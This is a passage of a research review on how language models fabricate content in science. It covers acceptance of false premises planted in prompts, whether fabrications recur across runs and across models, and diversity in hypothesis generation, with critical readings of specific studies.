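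They conclude that the main problem is retrieval and that the model has much of the knowledge. But GPT-4o may often have picked the right author list because it knew which researchers work on a topic, without having any record of the paper. Its score dropped when the wrong options included a real collaborator of the first author, which fits this explanation, but it stayed far above chance. Either way, the model had relevant information, so not all of its wrong answers are like guesses at a birthday it has no information about.

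A further experiment used two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, whose internal states the researchers could read. A simple regression on the state at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, predicted about 60% of the variation in papers' citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% from the words of the title alone. Error rates were far lower for papers where the internal signal for prominence was strong, and suppressing this signal caused errors on papers that the model otherwise got right.

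The invented author names follow a loose pattern, but it would not help anyone guess which name a model will attach to a given paper. When each name was counted every time it appeared, the mix of ethnic origins closely matched that of real authors. For some groups, the models used fewer distinct names than appear in the literature.

### False details planted in the prompt

A prompt can influence the content of an error much more directly by containing the error itself. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 short clinical cases, each containing one invented detail, such as a laboratory test or a disease that doesn't exist. They counted a response as a hallucination if it repeated or elaborated on the detail as though it were real.

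The models repeated a detail planted in the prompt, such as a nonexistent disease, in 50% to 82% of cases. Without the planted detail, the rate would be close to zero, because a model would almost never mention that particular disease. Planted details therefore predict the content of errors better than any property of a topic or paper does. Chen and Wang's "CCCC formulas" were an informal example of the same effect.

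Adding a one-line warning to the prompt reduced the average fabrication rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, the best of the six models, it fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. If unlucky random draws caused these errors, temperature would probably affect the rate, so this result suggests that the invented detail makes the false elaboration one of the most probable continuations.

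Newer models still have this problem. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5. According to summaries by two software companies, Respan and OwnYourAI (in its *Enterprise AI Analysis*), GPT-5 accepted the planted detail in 65% of cases without the warning. OwnYourAI puts the rate with the warning at under 8%. If these secondhand figures are right, GPT-5 accepted the detail more often than GPT-4o by default, but the warning helped it much more. Adding that one sentence to the prompt would then change the rate more than switching between the two models.

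The test has no matching cases that contain unusual but real details. A model that rejected every unfamiliar term would therefore score perfectly, but in research it would also reject rare diseases and recent discoveries. Researchers would need matching cases to measure how often the warning makes a model reject real details.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, classes the original study as unrealistic because it misrepresents facts on purpose. That is a fair criticism of the study's rates, since few doctors would put an invented disease in a prompt. But scientists can introduce false premises by accident, for example by copying a hallucinated reference from a published paper into a prompt. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the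 hallucinated references were still there.

Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, used a similar design in orthodontics, with 45 questions that name something nonexistent. They point out that counting errors can hide how serious they are, because acting on an invented treatment protocol is different from seeing an invented citation. The same applies to research proposals, where an invented mechanism can lead a laboratory to run the wrong experiment, which is more serious than losing an hour looking for an invented reference.

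### What search changes

The citation experiments by Niimi and by Zhong and colleagues made models answer from memory. Many assistants can now search the web, so the error rates in those experiments are weak evidence of how often such an assistant would invent an author. Zhong and colleagues warn against using them to estimate this.

Search doesn't eliminate the problem, though. Zhong and colleagues cite Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, as evidence that assistants with search still make reference errors at non-trivial rates. In the audit, the share of hallucinated references kept growing through August 2025, when search was already common. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise from mid-2024 may reflect new tools that gather citations automatically from the web. Search could still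 make each reference more reliable, because in the formula above $f$ can fall while $u$ rises faster.

It is less clear whether obscure topics remain riskier when a model can search, a question Zhong and colleagues leave open. A little-cited paper may be as easy to find by its exact title as a famous one, which would largely remove the effect of citation counts. But when the literature is thin, a vague request for "evidence on this topic" may still return few relevant documents, and the model may fill the gap with fabrications.

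A search can also return a real paper that doesn't support the claim attached to it. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than invented titles and harder to detect, but they don't count it in their audit.

### From citations to hypotheses

Rarity probably also increases fabrication in the factual claims of a research proposal, such as what a protein does, because a model without search has to recall these claims as it would an author list. If so, fabricated support will be most common in the areas where scientists most want new ideas, since there is less left to discover about well-studied proteins.

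The size of the effect can't carry over from author lists to mechanisms, because an author list has one right answer, while a model's description of a mechanism can be too vague to refute, as when it says a protein is "involved in cell signalling". Models might therefore make fewer errors about mechanisms than about authors, or graders might just catch fewer of them.

The way people ask for hypotheses may also increase the risk of fabrication. Asking for ten mechanisms with supporting evidence is similar to asking for 20 citations on a topic with a dozen trials, or for an author list with no option to abstain. Researchers could easily test whether asking for "up to ten, and say where the evidence runs out" produces fewer fabrications.

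The finding on planted details is the most directly relevant of these, because a request for a hypothesis usually contains premises, as in "Given that this protein activates that pathway, propose a treatment." If the premise is false, everything the model builds on it carries the same error. Models have also accepted false causal hypotheses in other tests. The scientist who wrote the prompt can prevent this kind of fabrication more easily than someone who sees only the output.

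Researchers could directly test how much of the risk of fabrication comes from the subject of the prompt by asking about the functions of perhaps 100 proteins, ranging from those with a handful of published papers to those with several thousand. They would use the same wording for each protein and run every prompt ten times with search and ten times without. Biologists would then check the stated functions without knowing how well studied each protein is. The analysis should count each protein, not each response, as one observation, to avoid the problem with Linardon and colleagues' six reviews.

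## Does the same prompt produce the same fabrication again?

Models repeat a false detail in the prompt more than half the time. When the prompt contains no false detail, a model that fabricates on every run may invent something different each time.

Most of the experiments below used factual questions or requests for code, and only the last concerns hypotheses.

### Sixty-one prompts, twenty runs each

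In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) ran 61 prompts 20 times each on Qwen2.5-1.5B at a temperature of 0.7. This model has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models scientists normally ask for research ideas. Some prompts contained a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," and others mentioned people, places or theories that don't exist. A program searched each output for keywords and labelled it correct, hallucinated or neither.

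For 27 prompts, at least two runs were correct and at least two were hallucinated. Akarlar calls these prompts bifurcating.

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Bifurcating | Share of runs hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entity | 22 | 8 | 89% |
| False premise | 14 | 12 | 50% |
| Factual question | 14 | 4 | 23% |
| Common misconception | 3 | 1 | 12% |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2 | 9% |
| Multi-step question | 4 | 0 | 0% |

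These counts come from Akarlar's prompt-by-prompt results, but the paper's summary lists 13 bifurcating false-premise prompts, which would bring the total to 28. The rate for factual questions may be too low, because 61% of those outputs matched neither set of keywords.

Ten runs of the Amazon prompt rejected the premise and ten accepted it. But when the prompt began "The Edict of Valstrom, proclaimed in 1534, declared that", 19 of 20 runs made up details of this fictitious edict. Of the 22 prompts about invented entities, 12 led to a hallucination in at least 19 runs.

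The variance split from the earlier worked example can also be applied to the listed counts. Exactly half of the 1,220 runs contained a hallucination, so the total variance is 0.25. After subtracting chance variance, the prompt accounts for about 55% of the total. This share depends heavily on the mix of prompts. Among the invented-entity prompts alone, it is about 9%, because nearly all of them have high hallucination rates.

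The keywords show only that the model made something up about the edict, so its 19 hallucinated runs could contain 19 different declarations. Akarlar's results therefore show whether a model fabricates again when given the same prompt, but not whether it repeats the same fabrication.

#### When the runs separate

Akarlar also looked for the point at which correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt start to differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was zero before the first token, because the prompt is the same. Immediately after the first token, it exceeded 0.5 in 23 of the 25 prompts analysed.

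For some prompts this is unsurprising. A model completing "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" has to start with the answer, and it wrote either "Naypyidaw" or, wrongly, "Yangon". For other prompts, the first token can't be the whole explanation. The correct and hallucinated runs that Akarlar gives as an example for the Amazon prompt both begin with "it".

#### Predicting the rate before the model writes

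Akarlar trained probes, which are simple statistical models, to predict from the model's internal state how often each prompt would lead to a hallucination. The probes used the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Each probe learned from 60 of the 61 prompts and predicted the rate for the other one. At the best of the model's 28 layers, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.776.

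With so few prompts, a probe might find a pattern by luck. To test this, Akarlar shuffled the hallucination rates among the prompts and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. No shuffled version reached 0.776, and 99% stayed below 0.357.

This baseline rules out chance, but the probe may only be detecting the type of prompt. The correlation was −0.05 within the invented-entity prompts, −0.20 within the false-premise prompts, and 0.45 within the factual questions, where it was not statistically significant. The invented-entity prompts had such similar rates that there was little to predict, but the rates for false-premise prompts ranged from 5% to 100%.

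Predicting each prompt's rate from the average of the other prompts of its type gives a correlation of about 0.84, slightly better than the probe's. The experiment therefore shows that the input predicts the risk, but not that the model's internal state adds anything to what a reader could see in the prompt.

#### Switching a run from right to wrong

To test for causes, Akarlar used activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Akarlar ran three trials on each of eight bifurcating prompts, or 24 trials per layer.

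Copying a hallucinated run's state into a correct run produced a hallucination in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer. Copying a correct run's state into a hallucinated run produced a correct answer in 33.3% of trials at its most effective layer, compared with 10.4% when Akarlar reran the prompts without copying anything. Akarlar concludes that hallucination acts as an attractor, a state that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

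This asymmetry may come from the choice of prompts. If only 10.4% of fresh runs were correct, up to 89.6% hallucinated, so the 87.5% rate after patching may be no higher than the rate without it. Akarlar also didn't check whether a state copied from an unrelated prompt would make a correct run go wrong just as often.

The results are noisy too. Three parts of the study included the same correction, at layer 20 just after the first token, and it worked in 5, 7 and 3 of 24 trials. Akarlar acknowledges the small samples and calls the best-layer results exploratory.

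The counts are stronger evidence than the patching, and they support part of each view. On the 27 bifurcating prompts, random sampling decided whether the output was right or wrong, as we would expect if fabrications were arbitrary. But the type of prompt largely determined how often the model fabricated, and for many invented entities it fabricated again on almost every rerun.

### Wrong answers that never change

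Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, checked whether a model gives the same wrong answer again. They call an error self-consistent if a model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further answers, sampled at temperature 0.5, all have the same meaning. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions.

Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between runs, but the number of self-consistent errors, which repeat across runs, stayed about the same or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 300 varying errors and 100 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each. The larger model is more accurate, but checking for errors by rerunning questions would miss half of its errors, compared with a quarter of the small model's.

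The number of self-consistent errors depends on the temperature and the cut-off. A higher temperature would make more answers vary and so reduce the count. The cut-off is strict because all 15 samples must agree, so a wrong answer with a 95% chance of appearing in each run would pass only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). Many errors that Tan and colleagues classed as inconsistent may therefore be highly repetitive.

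Detectors that look for disagreement among a model's answers fail on self-consistent errors. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at separating varying errors from correct answers, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The low scores partly follow from the definition, because self-consistent errors don't vary at all, while some correct answers vary a little.

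Probes trained on the models' internal states did better, but their scores also dropped, from 0.86–0.96 to 0.75–0.86. The internal states evidently contain some information about the errors even when the answers show no sign of them.

#### Confident errors about known facts

A model can also repeat an error on a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly in six out of six attempts, then asked them again in two other settings. In one, a child wanted help with a school project. In the other, two students, Alice and Bob, were preparing for a test, and the prompt contained a few spelling mistakes.

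Some of the answers became wrong. In the main comparisons, between 10% and 40% of these had a certainty above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

If these confident errors were noise, they would fall on different questions in each setting. Simhi and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of questions with a confident error in both settings by the number with one in either. Using the model's probability for its answer as the measure of certainty, they found an overlap of about 27% for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions. If each setting had 100 confident errors, that would mean about 43 were on the same questions. Randomly chosen sets of the model's hallucinations overlapped by less than 4%.

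For every model and measure of certainty, the overlap between the questions the model got confidently wrong in the two settings exceeded the random baseline. However, a question counts toward this overlap even if the model gives a different wrong answer in each setting. The experiment also changes the prompt, so it tests whether errors persist when the prompt is reworded, not whether they recur when the same prompt is sampled again.

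A rule that made the models abstain when uncertain left many of these errors in place, and the version of the rule that relied on varied samples missed the most errors. Further training to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. About 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

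*HACK* (2025) classifies hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and, separately, by how certain it is. A model that makes up Kalai's birthday lacks the knowledge and has low certainty, while in the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, the model has the knowledge and is highly certain of its wrong answer.

### Invented software packages

The clearest measurement of how often the same fabrication recurs comes from software. Programmers install ready-made packages by name from public registries, so anyone can check whether a package exists. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models and found that they often recommended packages that don't exist. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times.

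Help Net Security's *Package hallucination* reports that 43% of the invented package names came back in all ten runs, while 39% did not recur. The other 18% presumably came back in some runs but not all. Independently invented names would almost never match, so 43% is far above any plausible chance rate.

The two main figures together show that the invented names are a mixture of some that the model produces almost every time and others that it may never produce again. If every invented name had the same chance of returning, that chance would have to be about 92% per run for 43% of names to appear in all ten runs, and virtually no name would then fail to return at all.

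In Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and malicious packages LLM hallucinations in code generation*, Spracklen offers a possible reason why models invent package names. Only a finite number of packages exist, so a model can start a name with a few tokens that no real package name begins with, and it still has to finish the name. This resembles the early commitment that Akarlar describes. It would produce the same name repeatedly if the model usually starts with the same tokens and one ending is much more likely than the others.

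Some of the 43% may not be fabrications. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the main part of the study on five newer models. He found that earlier versions of his analysis had counted some correct code as hallucinated, because the name a Python program uses to import a package can differ from the name under which the registry lists it. Churilov had followed Spracklen and colleagues' method of extracting names, so their results may include similar mistakes. Correct imports miscounted as hallucinations would recur in every run and inflate the share of persistent names.

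Churilov found that, after corrections, the newer models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned. He ran each prompt only once per model, so his data can't be used to check whether the 43% figure still holds.

Repeated fabrications are a security risk in software because an attacker can register a package name that a model invented and fill the package with malicious code. The attack works only if the model suggests the same name to someone else. In research, the equivalent danger is that several scientists who ask similar questions are referred to the same nonexistent paper and take its reappearance as confirmation.

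### Wrong answers that scatter

In other results, wrong answers varied more than right ones. In *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026) put 200 questions to ten models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The questions were about events in 2020 and 2022, such as who won the men's singles at Wimbledon. Each model answered every question 150 times at a temperature of 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers.

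Ricco and colleagues then compared the embeddings of answers to the same question. Correct answers were generally closer together than hallucinated ones, and for most questions the difference was larger than when the researchers shuffled the labels. The two groups still overlapped heavily. On average, the distance between a correct and a hallucinated answer was only 1.13 times the distance between two answers of the same kind.

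Some of this scatter would occur whatever caused the errors. Only one man wins Wimbledon in a given year, so a model can wrongly name many other players. Like the invented dissertation titles, these wrong answers could vary and still follow an association. The prompt also asked for extensive, detailed answers, so two answers that named the same wrong winner could lie far apart because they described the final differently.

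More importantly, Ricco and colleagues dropped any question for which a model gave fewer than five correct or fewer than five hallucinated answers. This removed 22% of the questions on average. The remaining questions still had a hallucination rate of 81%, so many of the dropped ones were probably questions the model almost always got wrong, which are where self-consistent errors would appear. The scatter they found is compatible with Tan and colleagues' results because the two studies looked at different kinds of question.

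Ricco and colleagues infer from the mix of right and wrong answers that the models had the relevant knowledge but failed to retrieve it. Five correct answers out of 150 are weak evidence of knowledge. One question asked which country hosted the G7 summit, and picking one of the seven members at random would give the right answer about 21 times in 150.

### When models repeat their hypotheses

Repetition means something different when a prompt has many good answers. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *HypoSpace*, using artificial problems for which a computer can list every valid hypothesis. A hypothesis is valid if it is consistent with the observations, even if it is false.

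They used three kinds of problem:

- In the causal problems, the model sees which parts of a network change when someone disturbs one part, and proposes a diagram of causes that would explain this.
- In the spatial problems, it sees a structure of blocks from above and proposes how high each stack is. If three stacks can each be one to three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, valid hypotheses.
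- In the genetic problems, it sees some combinations of parental traits with the resulting offspring, and proposes a logical rule connecting them.

Suppose a model makes $N$ proposals for a problem with $H$ valid hypotheses. Let $v$ be the number of valid proposals, $d$ the number that don't repeat an earlier proposal, and $u$ the number that are both valid and not repeats. The three measures are

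$$\text{validity} = \frac{v}{N}, \qquad \text{uniqueness} = \frac{d}{N}, \qquad \text{recovery} = \frac{u}{H}$$

Suppose a problem has 20 valid hypotheses and a model makes 20 proposals. Eighteen fit the observations, but eight of those repeat earlier ones. The two invalid proposals are not repeats. Validity is then 18/20 (90%), uniqueness is 12/20 (60%), and recovery is 10/20 (50%). Someone who checked only whether each proposal fit the observations would see a 90% success rate and not notice that the model had missed half of the valid hypotheses.

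A recovery of 50% need not mean that the model strongly prefers certain hypotheses, because even 20 independent random draws from 20 valid hypotheses would contain repeats and cover about 64% of them on average (1 − 0.95²⁰). Chen and colleagues describe their samples as independent, but they gave each model its own earlier proposals. A model could therefore have avoided every repeat. The experiment tests whether it does so, not what happens when a user starts afresh.

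The table shows results for five models from 2024 and 2025 on the hardest causal and genetic problems. The number of proposals usually equalled the number of valid hypotheses.

| Model | Causal: validity | Causal: uniqueness | Causal: recovery | Genetic: validity | Genetic: uniqueness | Genetic: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 99% | 99% | 65% | 50% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% | 99% | 52% | 49% | 47% |
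| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 81% | 80% | 41% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 23% | 7% | 68% | 21% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 38% | 2% | 67% | 14% | 11% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that even leading models suffer from mode collapse. As the number of valid hypotheses grows, the models' proposals remain mostly valid, but they repeat more often and cover a smaller share of the valid hypotheses. GPT-4o fits this description well, since it recovered only 7% of the valid hypotheses on the causal problems, while random draws with the same validity would have recovered about half.

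The description fits the stronger models much less well. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found almost every valid hypothesis in the causal problems. On the genetic problems, Gemini's recovery was low mainly because only 52% of its proposals fitted the observations. Most of the proposals that fitted were different from each other.

The scoring for the genetic problems also counts some rules as different even though they always give the same result. It treats "A and B" as identical to "B and A", but treats "A" and "A and (A or B)" as different. A model that left out the longer version would score lower on recovery, though no geneticist would regard it as a separate explanation.

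These problems all have a short list of valid answers and precise rules for comparing them. A request for new drug combinations has neither, so nobody can calculate recovery for it. Two real proposals may also describe the same mechanism in different words, or name the same drugs but rely on different mechanisms.

Still, the possibility of mode collapse changes how a scientist should read repeated proposals. If a model suggests the same drug pair in eight of ten runs, the literature may strongly support that pair, or the model may tend to produce it whatever the evidence. A scientist can't tell which from the number of repeats. Comparing the reasons the model gives for the pair may be more useful. If it offers a different mechanism each time, most of those mechanisms are probably guesses, even if the pair never changes.

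## Do different models make up the same things?

A scientist who keeps getting the same drug pair from one model might ask a second model the same question. If the second model gives the same pair, that may not be independent support, because two models can agree simply by making the same mistakes.

Most of the experiments below used quizzes, exam questions or short pieces of writing. Only one compared hypotheses from different models.

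### Quizzes about things that don't exist

In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had models write quiz questions about invented concepts and other models answer them. The 13 models came from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families, and all are now at least two years old.

1. A model writes a four-option question about a made-up concept, presents the concept as real, and marks one option as correct.
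2. In a second version, it first writes a textbook paragraph about the concept, then a question about the paragraph.
3. Another model sees only the question and its options, in shuffled order, and picks one.

One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the Zorban faith. The options included the Dance of the Solar Serpents and the Rising of the Blue Comet. No such faith exists, so a model with no other clue would choose the answer marked correct 25% of the time. Across 8,840 questions in 17 subjects, models chose it 54% of the time on direct questions and 86% of the time on questions about a paragraph they had not seen, excluding questions they declined to answer.

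The wording might give the answer away, so Zhou and colleagues tested several possible clues:

- For most of the models that wrote questions, the correct option was the longest in over half of the paragraph-based questions. Always picking the longest option would beat chance but fall well short of 86%.
- Picking the option with the most predictable wording, as measured by four open models, gave the right answer to about a third of the direct questions and about half of the paragraph-based ones.
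- Three AI researchers answered 340 of the questions and scored far below the models. They too did better on the paragraph-based questions, without knowing which those were.

Several clues together might explain the scores, though no single clue does. For instance, one question describes an invented physical quantity as "directly proportional" to the square of a particle's angular momentum and asks how the quantity relates to energy density. The answer marked correct is that it is also "directly proportional" to energy density.

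Like the BrainBench test with paired abstracts, the quiz measures whether a model can recognize an answer, not whether it would invent one. To test for shared fabrications, researchers would need to remove the answer options and count how often a second model gave the same answer as the first.

In the experiment, older models, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored at or barely above chance. Versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B without chat training did about as well as the chat versions. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that the agreement comes from the pretraining data. That is plausible, but the older models may have been bad at multiple-choice questions of any kind, and the study had no matching set of real questions to check this.

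### Agreement on the wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used real exam questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted only the questions that both models got wrong.

This changes the chance baseline. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that pick wrong options at random will agree a third of the time, not a quarter. If a share $p_k$ of the questions has $k$ options, the baseline is

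$$\sum_k \frac{p_k}{k-1}$$

The data come from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which makes its baseline much lower than HELM's.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Both rates are far above the baseline, but the baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose the three wrong options on every question attract 70%, 20% and 10% of errors. Two models that err independently would then agree on 54% of the questions they both get wrong (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), close to the HELM figure. Much of the agreement could come from the questions. Wrong answers by human test-takers would make a better baseline, since people also fall for tempting options.

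Tempting wrong options can't fully explain why models make the same errors, because some pairs of models agreed far more than others on the same questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. This suggests that models with different brand names can be nearly the same model.

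In a regression on pairs of models, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate on Hugging Face, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. For two HELM models of average accuracy from different developers, the regression predicts 60% agreement. If both are one standard deviation more accurate, it predicts about 74%. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy adds about 5 points.

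Better models may agree on more of their errors without becoming more alike. An accurate model gets fewer questions wrong, and those may be the ones with an especially tempting wrong option or an error in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer will count as agreeing on an error.

### Similar style or similar claims?

Open-ended requests have no fixed options, so researchers must measure agreement another way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests from real conversations, such as writing a product description or a metaphor. Each model answered every request 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers compared the embeddings of the responses.

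When two different models answered the same request, the average similarity between their responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some responses shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, both began a description of phone cases with "Elevate your iPhone with our". Responses to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues present that range as a guide to the scale rather than a matched baseline. Two texts about phone cases will resemble each other more than they resemble a text about religion, whoever writes them.

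*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding baseline. It took answers from 43 of the original study's models and compared those that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as likening time to a river or to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did.

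Two models could therefore score at the bottom of the original range without sharing an idea. Scores at the top are harder to explain this way. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of pairs in the original study, and they conclude that a smaller effect remains. But the 61.2% figure comes from responses by the same model, so it is better evidence of mode collapse than of agreement between models.

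Counting ideas avoids the problem with embeddings, and in one study it showed that models shared an idea and not just a style. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors about time and had another model, Claude Fable 5, label what each of the 750 responses compared time to. Of the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% compared time to a river. The chance that two of these responses drawn at random would both do so is about 72% (0.851²).

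But the answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Nobody can say whether the models are more uniform than people without human answers to the same request. The researchers tried to collect some online but suspected that most of them were machine-written.

They also told the models to avoid the metaphor that most language models would produce. This cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%, averaged over the 12 topics and counting only responses with an identifiable idea. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

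Embeddings could mislead even more with research proposals, because two proposals that contradict each other may use almost the same words. To measure agreement, researchers would need to compare specific claims, such as which protein is involved and whether its activity rises or falls.

### Hypotheses from 26 models

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, compared models on actual research questions. They started with 121,640 recent preprints, of which 68% were in biology, 20% in medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. For each preprint, a language model extracted the authors' hypotheses and, separately, the research puzzle and its background. The team discarded cases where the background or puzzle revealed the authors' hypotheses. They then had 26 models from eight providers propose hypotheses from the puzzle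 and background alone.

Models that answer directly produced the most similar hypotheses. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, differed more from these models and from each other. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company had more similar ideas, which fits the small effect of developer on HELM. A scientist who wants varied ideas might gain more from using reasoning models than from switching companies. But the comparison relies on embeddings, so some of the variety may be in the wording rather than in the ideas.

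#### What models leave out

The models also shared a tendency to rarely propose null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect, difference or relationship, for example that a gene variant does not affect the risk of a disease. Every model proposed them less often than the human authors, who also did so rarely. Systems that searched the web during their work had the same shortfall. The paper's abstract overstates this result by claiming that no model spontaneously proposes null hypotheses.

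Bao and colleagues attribute this to publication bias. Scientists publish positive findings more readily than null ones, so the training data contains few examples of null claims. This is reasonable, but the comparison may exaggerate the gap. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, and an author who has already found no effect is more likely to put forward a null hypothesis, whereas the models did not have the results.

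If models rarely propose that a gene has no effect, they are likely to agree that it has one, so their agreement is weak evidence about the gene. Asking each model for the strongest argument that the gene has no effect would be a better test than counting how many models propose an effect.

#### Expert and automated ratings

The researchers also sent each author five hypotheses about the puzzle in that author's paper, chosen to differ as much as possible. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings, covering 25,139 hypotheses in total. They scored each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt it.

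Three language models rated the hypotheses with the same instructions. The correlation between their scores and the experts' was never above 0.35, so the models' scores accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the experts' scores (0.35²). The models gave mostly middling to fairly high scores and rarely used the extremes.

Asking a model to choose between two hypotheses worked better. The best of the three models then agreed with the expert on 59% to 61% of pairs, depending on which quality was being judged, compared with 50% by chance. Peer reviewers at academic conferences agreed 61% of the time about which of two papers was better. However, the models' choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

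Even the experts' probability scores measure only plausibility. Authors gave higher ones to ideas that resembled their own, and nobody tested the hypotheses.

### Three reasons for agreement

Suppose two models both propose that an obscure protein controls inflammation. There are at least three possible reasons:

- They may have learned from the same text. If a widely copied review article makes a mistake about the protein, both models may repeat it.
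- They may have had similar tuning after pretraining. Companies often reward similar kinds of answers, and some train models on text written by other models.
- The science may point to this answer. If related proteins control inflammation, two biologists who had never met might propose the same thing.

The existing evidence doesn't show which cause matters most. The quiz results suggest that models can agree without chat tuning, but tuning may still add to the agreement. Jiang and colleagues leave the causes to future work. The shortage of null hypotheses might come from the text, as Bao and colleagues argue, or from tuning that rewards definite answers.

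To separate the explanations, researchers could train small models on two collections of scientific text that share no papers. They would also train models on the same collection, and test every model before and after identical tuning. All the models would then propose mechanisms for proteins that laboratories had yet to study. The explanations predict different results:

| Comparison | Shared text | Shared tuning | Real regularity |
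|---|---|---|---|
| Separate collections instead of the same one | Agreement falls | Little change | Little change |
| Identical tuning added | Little change | Agreement rises | Little change |
| Later laboratory results | Shared ideas do no better | Shared ideas do no better | Shared ideas do better |

The last row uses equally familiar ideas that only one model proposed as the comparison. This row matters because two collections with no papers in common could still contain the same popular misconception. If the causes combine, the experiment would show how much each contributes.

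The chance baseline also has to allow for common answers that two models might give for almost any protein. Researchers could estimate this baseline by comparing one model's proposals about a protein with the other model's proposals about a different protein from the same field. Only agreement above the baseline would be specific to the protein.

A scientist can run a simpler check with commercial models by giving two of them the same experimental data, once with the real protein names and once with codes such as P1 and P2. If the models agree only when given the real names, the agreement comes from what they already learned about those proteins, which may be correct or a shared mistake. If they still agree when given only the codes, the agreement probably comes from the data in the prompt.

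## Do unsupported ideas turn out to be right?

A hypothesis may be false even if several models propose it repeatedly. Under the last of the four tests set out earlier, a model's ideas have value only if they turn out right more often than comparable ideas chosen without the model. Researchers have rarely measured this. Many have instead asked people or other models how good the ideas look. Those who ran laboratory experiments tested small numbers of ideas, usually without comparable ideas chosen by experts or at random.

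### How many invented concepts look plausible?

In *Beyond Noise*, Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-max invent 32,400 technical concepts from 450 existing ones, 150 each from communications engineering, electromagnetics and AI. They asked for concepts that either stayed within the original field or combined it with another. Some prompts just asked for a new concept. Others had the model break the original into elements, modify the most promising ones and rebuild the concept around them.

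Eight of the researchers then rated a sample of 360 concepts for novelty and plausibility, on scales from 1 to 5. Each concept received blind scores from three of them, which the team averaged. They set the threshold for plausibility at 4 because a score of 3 still allowed minor flaws such as leaps in logic.

| Average rating | Concepts | Share of all 360 | Share of the 81 highly novel |
|---|---|---|---|
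| Novelty 4 or more, plausibility 4 or more | 17 | 4.7% | 21% |
| Novelty 4 or more, plausibility below 4 | 64 | 17.8% | 79% |
| Novelty below 4 | 279 | 77.5% | – |

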